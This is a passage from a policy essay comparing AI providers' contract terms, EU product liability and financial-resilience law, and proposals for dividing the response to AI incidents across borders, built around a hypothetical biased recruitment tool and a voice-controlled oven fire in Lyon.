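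The clause works in only one direction, because Mistral does not promise to pass a warning from Munich to a customer in Madrid. Mistral also forbids customers to report a serious incident involving its products to an authority unless the law requires it. While the AI Act's high-risk rules are postponed, this ban could stop a firm from volunteering a useful report.

If a customer needs information to comply with AI law, Mistral promises to answer a sufficiently precise request within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. If the Munich firm asked on 9 March, the answer could arrive as late as 23 March, the last day for the firm to report to the French authority. Mistral may still withhold trade secrets, but this promise is the closest any of the three companies' standard terms come to the written agreement that Article 25(4) of the AI Act will require.

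Standard terms can also change. According to ConductAtlas, Mistral's main commercial terms used to let a customer object to a material update and keep the old terms for up to 12 months. Since 25 September 2026, for most updates, a customer who objects can only stop using the service before the change takes effect. A firm that wants to rely on an incident clause for several years should therefore put it in a signed contract.

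### How long an old model remains available

Retirement is the one event for which all three companies set a notice period. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, and it sometimes gives exactly that. For example, it announced on 23 November 2026 that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and at least three for specialised versions and image models, but may give only about two weeks for previews. It can give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. It gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1, which was not a preview.

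Sixty days is short for an investigation. In the Lyon timeline, 34 days passed between the update and the recruiter's discovery. If Anthropic had announced the old version's retirement on the day of the update, the Munich firm would have had 26 days left to compare the two versions. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of retired models long-term, so a later comparison may be technically possible, but customers have no stated right to one.

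The contracts do little to preserve logs. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement required the company to delete a customer's content within 30 days after the contract ended, unless the law required it to keep the data or the customer agreed otherwise. A firm that cancelled after a failure could therefore trigger the deletion of its own evidence, so it should request the records before cancelling.

### Who pays when a customer is sued

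All three companies offer an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the cost of certain claims by outsiders, in this case claims about intellectual property. The model provider might pay if a publisher sued the Munich firm because the model had copied a book, but it would not pay if a rejected applicant sued the firm for discrimination.

The customer's own indemnity can be much broader. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, the customer covers claims related to any application it has built on the service. If an applicant sued OpenAI over the CV tool, the Munich firm could therefore have to pay OpenAI's legal bill, even if the model had caused the bias. Anthropic's indemnity is narrower, covering claims about customers' inputs and about uses that break its rules. But a CV is an input, so the difference may not help the firm much.

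The companies also cap what a customer can recover from them, normally at the fees paid over the previous 12 months. Suppose the Munich firm pays €3,000 a month for the model, and 400 applicants win €2,000 each from the agency, which recovers the €800,000 from the firm. The firm could get back at most €36,000 from the model provider, or 4.5% of what it paid the agency. It might get nothing, because the contracts exclude indirect losses and largely supply the service "as is".

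OpenAI's May 2025 agreement removed its liability cap for gross negligence, which is also the central issue in Delta's claim against CrowdStrike. Anthropic's cap expressly covers negligence and strict product liability, as far as the law permits. European customers contract with Anthropic's Irish company, and an arbitrator in Dublin decides disputes under Irish law, so they at least do not have to sue in California.

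The table compares the three companies' terms. OpenAI's entries on changes and liability come from the May 2025 agreement. Mistral's entries on retirement and liability come from its terms for sales through partners.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Mistral AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before retiring a model | At least 60 days | 6 months for most models; less for others | 6 months |
| Notice of other changes | None in the main terms | If an update materially reduces functionality | If the model's documentation changes substantially |
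| Indemnity for the customer | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Cap on liability | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence and some other cases | 12 months' fees, except for injury caused by negligence and some other cases |

### Do the terms forbid high-risk uses?

Contracts and liability law mostly set conditions. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit automating high-stakes decisions in employment and other sensitive areas without human review. If no recruiter checked the Lyon tool's automatic rejections, the tool would break that rule and OpenAI could suspend the firm's access. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 requires a qualified person to review CV screening, but this applies to consumer-facing products, not to dealings between businesses. A tool sold to a recruitment agency may therefore fall outside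 the requirement.

Mistral states that it supplies no high-risk AI systems, but its terms expressly recognise that customers may build them. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, say that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. The terms also make customers responsible for supervising OpenAI's agents and for what those agents do on their behalf.

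### Buying through a reseller

A customer who uses a model through a reseller can end up with two contracts and no obvious source of help. Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026), in force since 28 May, create a direct agreement between Mistral and anyone who uses its models through a cloud company. They also make the cloud company the customer's "sole point of contact", including for support. Under these terms, the Munich firm would have a contract with Mistral, which understands the model, but would have to send its questions to the cloud company, which rents out the servers.

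Amazon's cloud service works in a similar way. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* says that a model may come with its seller's own licence, and lists the Israeli company AI21 Labs as the seller of its own models. AWS's service terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, classify other companies' models as "Third-Party Content". The customer therefore has to read the seller's terms to find out what help it can expect with the model. Retirement dates can also differ between platforms, and Anthropic tells cloud customers to check the dates for theirs and not to rely on receiving an email.

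### What a bank must have in its contract

Banks cannot accept such terms unchanged. DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, has applied since 17 January 2025. It leaves a bank fully responsible for meeting its legal duties when it buys technology, but it also specifies what the contract must contain. Article 30 requires every technology supplier to help the bank when an incident affects the service, either free or at a price agreed beforehand, and to cooperate with the bank's regulators.

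Contracts for critical or important functions must also give the bank rights of inspection and audit, oblige the supplier to report developments that could materially affect its service, and provide for a transition period if the bank leaves. A bank that used a hosted model to approve loans would probably need all these terms from the model's supplier. If the bank bought a finished tool from the Munich firm, the firm would have to accept the terms and try to get matching promises from its own supplier.

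DORA is weaker in a case like Lyon, because a model that runs normally but gives some borrowers unfair scores may not count as an incident. The bank itself might have to add that kind of fault to the contract. The approach is still a good one, because a small firm has a much better chance of getting a large supplier to promise help with incidents if the law forbids the supplier's customers to buy without that promise.

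DORA also lets EU financial supervisors oversee technology suppliers that they designate as critical. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral. A bank that gets Claude through AWS's Bedrock therefore buys it from a supervised company, but the supervision covers the cloud company's resilience, not the fairness of Claude's answers.

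Supervisors can inspect a designated company, make recommendations and impose daily penalties if it withholds information. Banks can keep using a designated company from outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months. That gives authorities more leverage over the company than an authorised representative under the AI Act does.

### A fire in Lyon

Product liability law makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. Lawyers disagreed about whether the EU's first product liability directive, from 1985, covered software. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 settles the question by defining software as a product, whether it comes on a device or runs in the cloud, and its recitals expressly include AI systems.

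Suppose a company in Toronto makes an oven that takes spoken instructions, and a US company's hosted model turns them into commands. The US company updates the model, which then sometimes ignores the second half of a sentence. A tenant in Lyon tells the oven to heat to 220 degrees and switch off after half an hour. The oven stays on and starts a fire that burns the tenant's hands, ruins the furniture and destroys the only copies of some family photographs.

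The directive covers all three kinds of harm: injury, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It does not cover the oven itself, or property used only for work. The tenant could claim against several companies:

- the Toronto company, as the oven's manufacturer;
- the US company, if its model was a defective component that made the oven defective;
- the company that imported the oven into the EU;
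- a manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU.

If there is no importer or representative, the tenant can claim against a business that stores and ships the product in the EU. A shop may also be liable if it fails to name a responsible company within a month of being asked. These rules give the tenant somebody to sue in Europe, which matters because a French judgment can be hard to enforce in North America. Someone appointed as a representative under the AI Act may plausibly count as one under these rules too, and could face a claim for the whole loss.

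The US company would have a reasonable defence, because a component maker is not liable if the fault lies in the design of the finished product. A well-designed oven should have an ordinary timer that switches it off whatever the model does. A court might also have to decide whether a model on its own is a product, since the directive names AI systems but not models. It probably is, either as software or as a "related service", meaning a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions.

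### Updates, missing updates and evidence

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. That defence fails if the defect came from a software update within the manufacturer's control, which includes changes by another company that the manufacturer authorised or consented to. The Toronto company did not write the US company's update, but it chose to connect its ovens to a model that the US company could change. A court could well treat that choice as consent. The AI Act is much less clear about who answers for such an update.

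A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to release an update. If the Toronto company knew that strangers could switch on its ovens over the internet and never released a fix, it could not escape liability by pointing to the sale date or blaming the attacker. The directive does not itself oblige anyone to publish updates, and a tenant who ignored an available fix might receive less compensation. Unless national law excludes this defence, manufacturers can also argue that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. That argument would be weak here, because testing with a few two-part instructions would have revealed the fault.

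The tenant still has to prove the defect, the harm and the causal link between them. Once the claim is plausible, however, a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the tenant has shown that the defect or link is likely. Defendants can rebut these presumptions.

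Disclosure covers only evidence the defendant has. The importer may have only invoices, and the Toronto company may have no record of what happened inside the model. The tenant therefore has a reason to sue the US company too, even if the importer could pay the full amount.

No contract can limit what the tenant recovers. If several companies are liable, each owes the whole sum and can then seek a share from the others. The Toronto company accepted the model provider's liability cap, so the cap may limit the share it can recover from the provider. The directive expressly lets a small software maker and its customer agree that the maker will not have to contribute. It has no such rule for large makers, so a cap's protection for a large model provider may depend on national law and the wording of the contract.

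Free open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. If the oven ran on a model from a volunteer project, the Toronto company would be liable but the volunteers would not. A company that gives away model weights to attract paying customers would find it harder to claim this exemption.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Germany's government approved a bill in December 2025, but states often miss such deadlines. A delay would matter to the tenant, because a directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company. Until the national law took effect, a court would have to apply the older rules and interpret them in line with the directive as far as their wording allowed. The older rules also continue to cover products placed on the market before the changeover.

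### Why the rejected applicants cannot use it

The directive covers injury, damage to property and destruction of data, and a lost job interview is none of these. Its recitals state that discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses do not by themselves create liability. A medically recognised psychological illness counts as an injury, so an applicant who developed one could try to claim, but would still have to show that the CV tool was unsafe and not only unfair.

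The applicants have better prospects under discrimination law. EU rules require a recruiter to disprove discrimination once an applicant has established facts that suggest it. Getting those facts is difficult, and in Lyon they are in the agency's records. In the *Meister* case of 2012, the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to know whether the employer had hired someone else, although a refusal to give any information could count against the employer. A successful claim would normally be against the agency or the employer, leaving the agency to recover what it could from Munich.

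The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help with such claims. It would have applied where national law requires the victim to prove fault. A court could have ordered disclosure of evidence about a high-risk system and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission gave discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as an example of what the directive would cover.

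The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and did so later that year. Axel Voss, who was handling it in the European Parliament, called the decision a strategic mistake. Opponents of the proposal had argued that the AI Act and the new product liability rules were enough. That is a fair argument for the oven but not for the CV tool, which the product liability rules don't cover. Victims of biased AI now depend on discrimination law, data protection law and each country's general rules on fault, and they have no common EU right to evidence about the system.

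Even under the withdrawn proposal, a court could not have ordered a US company that had supplied only the model to produce its records. The disclosure rules covered providers and users of high-risk AI systems, so they would have applied to the Munich firm and the agency.

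## How should the duty to respond be divided?

Existing laws differ on who should lead the response when a model fails. EU law assigns this role mainly to the system provider, and California law mainly to the model's developer. Some lawyers and researchers would also put one company in charge, while others would split the work by task and add a coordinator to handle anything left unassigned.

Teichmann's four criteria can be used to compare these answers: who controls the relevant part of the system, who could foresee the harm, who benefits from the product, and who has the skills and resources to act. In the Lyon case, they point to different companies. The US company controls the model, the Munich firm controls the instructions and the cut-off score, and the agency decides whether a person checks the rejections. The US company can foresee that a language model may be biased in general,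 but Teichmann expects whoever uses AI for hiring to anticipate discrimination and check for it. All three companies earn or save money through the tool. Only the US company can retrain a hosted model, and only the agency can find the rejected applicants.

For unclear cases, Teichmann suggests asking who controls the faulty aspect of the model and can correct it. This test leaves out foreseeability and benefit, which is sensible when something needs fixing quickly. Benefit is a better guide to who should pay, because a company can profit from a faulty tool without being able to repair it.

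### The case for the deployer

The deployer chose to use AI for this purpose, is closest to the people harmed and can usually stop using it within minutes. People also notice many failures that software misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

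US law comes closest to this answer. Teichmann writes that employers and banks are liable under existing laws for discriminatory or unfair results, and that they use their contracts to press suppliers for bias audits, documentation and indemnities. Teichmann also warns that if only providers had duties, deployers might use AI recklessly because the provider had certified it. The case for giving deployers duties is stronger for AI agents. Meyers and colleagues point out that an agent's deployer typically defines its goals, limits and operating environment, so the risks can come as much from the deployer as from the provider.

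However, the deployer is often a poor party to lead the investigation, even though it is the right one to stop the harm. A deployer that sees the harm usually can't see the cause. The agency in Lyon can stop using its tool, but it can't tell whether the same model is harming applicants in Madrid. A small recruitment agency also can't press its suppliers through contracts as easily as a large bank can. Some harm is so widely spread that, as Sidhu and colleagues note, neither provider nor deployer may detect it unless the people affected complain, and an applicant who doesn't know that a model scored the CV has little reason to complain.

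### The case for the system provider

Authorities and victims need to know whom to contact, and the system provider's name is on the product. Meyers and colleagues see a clear advantage in making one company primarily accountable before a product goes on sale. The other companies then don't have to repeat its checks, and it has a strong incentive to make its suppliers cooperate. EU lawmakers chose this approach for high-risk systems. The Munich firm could plausibly lead the response because it deals with both its clients and its supplier.

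But Meyers and colleagues defend the approach only for the period before sale. They fear that fixed roles will encourage companies to blame each other afterwards, when harm may arise in ways that nobody planned for. In December 2025, 36 experts from 12 countries discussed this problem in London. *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026), a summary by The Future Society, the non-profit that organised the meeting, explains that no company sees the whole chain and that confidentiality clauses typically stop companies from comparing data. Each can then plausibly claim that the harm began elsewhere.

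A system provider is also responsible for only one product, while the fault may be in a model that hundreds of products share. If each provider investigates only its own product, each sees a small part of the evidence, and no one is responsible for the shared fault. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* makes a related objection to the European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents, which focuses on one-time failures that involve a single AI agent.

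### The case for the model provider

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) argued early on, in *Deployment corrections*, that model developers should prepare to respond. They were concerned with catastrophic risks that might emerge only after release, and set out a process for preparing, monitoring, correcting the model and recovering afterwards. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) lists the corrections a developer can make: restrict certain users, limit how often customers can use the model, remove features, forbid particular uses or shut the model down. In the Lyon case, the US company could stop the updated model from scoring job applicants and leave its other uses alone.

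The model provider may also be the first to see a problem. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that for most types of AI incident, almost nobody except the developer can see the danger before it causes harm. Developers also have the least institutional incentive to report it. The people who could judge the harm cannot see what triggered it, which Gomez and colleagues consider an argument for mandatory reporting. Teichmann proposes that providers of models with systemic risk track significant products built on their models so that they can warn customers promptly, much as manufacturers do in a product recall.

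The Lyon failure reverses this pattern, because the evidence is in the agency's records and the US company has seen nothing unusual. To block the model's use in hiring, the company would first have to know which customers score applicants. It would need to monitor customers much more closely, which is hardest when they buy through a reseller. The company also has a commercial reason to hesitate, because if it withdraws a faulty model, it may lose customers to a rival that keeps a similar one running.

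This answer is harder to apply to models with open weights, because the developer cannot correct copies that other people run. Teichmann accepts that once a developer has released the weights freely, the burden shifts to whoever deploys the model.

### The case for dividing the tasks

Each organisation could instead be responsible for the steps it is able to take. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) sketches such a division for security incidents. Organisations that use AI would disable affected applications and contain compromised connections, while AI providers would retrain models, return to a safe version or cut off access. The same division would work for biased scores. The agency would stop using the tool and contact the applicants, the Munich firm would test the tool and warn its other clients, and the US company would restore the old version.

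Meyers and colleagues want this cooperation to extend along the whole chain. Every company would be responsible for ensuring that it and the others had the information they needed, especially to resolve incidents quickly. Authorities and users could then turn to any company in the chain. An agency that received a complaint from an applicant could not simply answer that the matter was Munich's responsibility.

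Companies may neglect a duty they all share. Meyers and colleagues acknowledge that the AI Act does not specify what happens if one company fails to give another the information it needs, and they call for clearer enforcement and a way to settle such disputes. Mengesha, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, adds that companies invest too little in preparing a coordinated response because particular companies pay for it while the benefits are spread thinly across everyone.

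Mengesha proposes that the parties exchange "if this happens, we will do that" plans in advance. For example, the US company might promise to restore the previous version within a day of receiving a documented test that shows bias. The parties also need to practise carrying out such promises. The experts in London warned that many organisations have never tested their response plans and that uncertainty about who is in charge wastes time in a crisis.

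A default leader would reduce that uncertainty. The system provider could remain responsible for getting each task done until another company accepted it. This would keep the main advantage of a single named owner without assuming the owner can do every task.

### A shared incident hub

The coordinator also needs a way to connect reports from companies that don't know each other. Meyers and colleagues propose a common database or information hub for AI incidents, and Schnurr repeated the proposal in June 2026. Their models for the hub include the CVE system for software vulnerabilities and the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing system, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) operates as a central exchange for safety information.

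Companies would describe incidents in a standard format. Authorities and AI providers would use the detailed records, and the public could see a less detailed version. Meyers and colleagues want guidelines on what competitors may share with each other without breaking competition law. Cloud platforms could help distribute warnings to their customers.

A Madrid firm's report to the hub could have alerted the Munich firm in February 2028, but only if both firms had recorded the model's exact version. Sidhu and colleagues ask how to count harm from one model spread across many deployments. If no one links the reports, a dozen small complaints may look unrelated.

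Meyers and colleagues would let industry build the hub and have the Commission consider stepping in if industry did not. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, already has a mandate to create secure channels for sharing information. But it plays no part in mandatory incident reporting, according to *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response*, a set of slides published by NIST, the US standards agency. A small firm in Madrid is also unlikely to report a problem to an association of large developers. The Commission would do better to set a date by which it will act if industry has not.

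Even a good hub would mainly collect and share reports. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that AI incident databases lack aviation's system for investigating what went wrong.

### How aviation investigates accidents across borders

The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, sets the rules for accident inquiries in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. The state where an accident occurs leads the inquiry. The states where the aircraft was designed, manufactured and registered, and where its operator is based, may each appoint a representative to take part. These representatives can bring technical advisers, examine the evidence and comment on the draft report. The inquiry's purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame.

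After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, Ethiopia led the inquiry, and US investigators took part because an American company made the aircraft. International aviation rules thus gave Ethiopia control of an inquiry into a foreign product and access to people who understood its design, although the US investigators later publicly disputed parts of Ethiopia's final report.

Many countries also separate investigation from regulation. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) describes the US system for aviation, in which the National Transportation Safety Board can visit the accident site, read flight logs and maintenance records and interview staff, but the Federal Aviation Administration makes any new safety rules. *Beyond Training* (2026), which draws on work by Chatzipanagiotis, recommends a similar separation for AI and would keep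 incident reporting separate from liability. It argues that without separate roles, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators politicise them.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* proposes letting one agency both investigate AI providers and order security changes. This might be faster, but engineers would have less reason to speak openly to investigators who could impose new rules on their employer. Separate bodies seem better for finding causes, as long as a regulator can stop the harm during the inquiry.

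### What would carry over to AI

Under a rule like Annex 13, France would lead the inquiry into the Lyon failure, and Germany and the US could send representatives. Engineers from the US company could run the same CVs through both versions of the model under French supervision. The French authority could then question people as well as read documents. The no-blame principle could also apply, as long as applicants kept a separate route to compensation.

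The evidence would be harder to preserve than after an air crash, because wreckage usually stays where it fell, while a provider could replace a hosted model several times before an inquiry began. Investigators would need to secure the old version and the logs on the first day. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, and make them available to investigators. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) says that people disagree more about what to measure in an AI model than about an airworthiness standard. France and the US might run the same test and still disagree about whether a difference of 1.5 points was a defect.

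An aircraft also crashes in one place, whereas a model with thousands of deployers can fail in dozens of countries at once, and under aviation's rule each of them could claim the lead. The countries would have to agree on one inquiry into the model, perhaps led by the first country to document the fault, while each authority dealt with the products and victims in its own territory. They would also need a way to find the other products built on the model, because there is no complete register of them like the national registers of airliners.

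The US has an established accident investigator to send to an aviation inquiry but no equivalent for AI. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation could lend experts. However, The Future Society notes that governments designed AI safety institutes to give technical support, without enforcement powers. Such an institute could do little if the US company refused to cooperate.

### Proposals for cross-border AI incidents

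There is no binding international procedure like Annex 13 for AI incidents yet, but several proposals contain parts of one. *Physical AI* (2026) calls for cross-border safety notices, coordinated corrective updates and shared investigation procedures. Investigators should be able to trace an event to the organisations responsible for the model, the hardware, the integration and any later changes. Countries could do this without adopting identical laws or automatically accepting each other's approvals.

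The Future Society's *International AI Governance* advocates common reporting, secure information sharing, early warnings and a coordinated response. The organisation's May 2026 report on the subject describes existing mechanisms as inadequate and proposes six pillars of shared infrastructure, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure* (2026). Most of the experts in London supported such infrastructure. Some doubted that common standards were possible, because countries differ in their risk tolerance, institutions and geopolitical interests.

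Existing organisations could start sooner than a new one. Chatham House, a British policy institute, suggests that the UN's office for digital and emerging technologies could write protocols for cross-border AI incidents without waiting for a treaty. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) proposes extending the work of the International Telecommunication Union, another UN agency, which already supports national teams that respond to computer incidents. Either body could pass on warnings, but a protocol alone would not give France access to the US company's records.

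Countries would also have to decide which incidents deserve international attention. Gomez and colleagues developed eight criteria for this and tried them on ten cases. They judged that five cases needed international coordination, two needed an alert and three needed no international response. Grok's sexualised images were among the five because the criteria group incidents with a common cause. Grok produced about 6,700 such images an hour at the peak, though one image on its own might seem a limited harm.

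The criteria gave a less convincing result for the school shooter whose violent conversations OpenAI had flagged. Under them, the case needed no international response because the AI had not caused the harm and might only have helped detect it. Yet a company in one country had information that police in another might have wanted. The Lyon failure would probably qualify for an alert, since it affects several countries but is well below the severity needed for full coordination. That seems about right, because the authorities in Paris, Rome and Vienna mainly need to see each other's findings.

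### Testing the answers

The table applies the four answers to the Lyon failure, once with a hosted model and once with an open-weight model whose developer does not reply.

| Who leads? | Hosted model | Open-weight model, silent developer |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Stops using the tool and contacts its applicants, but cannot find the cause | Can do the same, with no better access to the cause |
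| System provider | Disables the tool or works around the fault for all its clients, but may lose access to the old version | Can compare versions and repair its own copy, but other companies' products stay exposed |
| Model provider | Restores the old version and warns direct customers, once it learns of the fault | Does nothing |
| Whoever can do each task, with a coordinator | Can complete every task if the companies hand work over promptly | System provider repairs or withdraws its tool; coordinator warns the other users it can find |

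With a hosted model, the companies can together do everything needed, so the result depends on how quickly they pass on information. Putting the model provider in charge works well once somebody has told it about the fault, but doesn't help anyone discover the fault. Dividing the tasks works better because the other companies have work to do as soon as the agency discovers the fault.

Putting the model provider in charge fails completely with the open-weight model. Dividing the tasks still works, but it leaves the Munich firm with a repair it may be unable to make. Teichmann suggests that a small company that has fine-tuned an open model might reasonably have to do only two things, document the model's limits and test its own narrower use, while the original developer handles fundamental improvements. That is fair when the developer is making those improvements, but if the developer never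 replies, a warning in the manual won't help the next applicant the tool rejects.

In that case, the Munich firm should withdraw the tool until it can show that the fault is gone. A small firm may lose its main product as a result. But the firm chose a model that came without support, and it should not avoid that loss by leaving applicants exposed to the fault.

The coordinator could publish a notice that identifies the faulty file, and ask download sites and cloud companies to show it to people who download or rent the model from them. A firm in Madrid that had downloaded the file a year earlier would still have to find the notice on its own.
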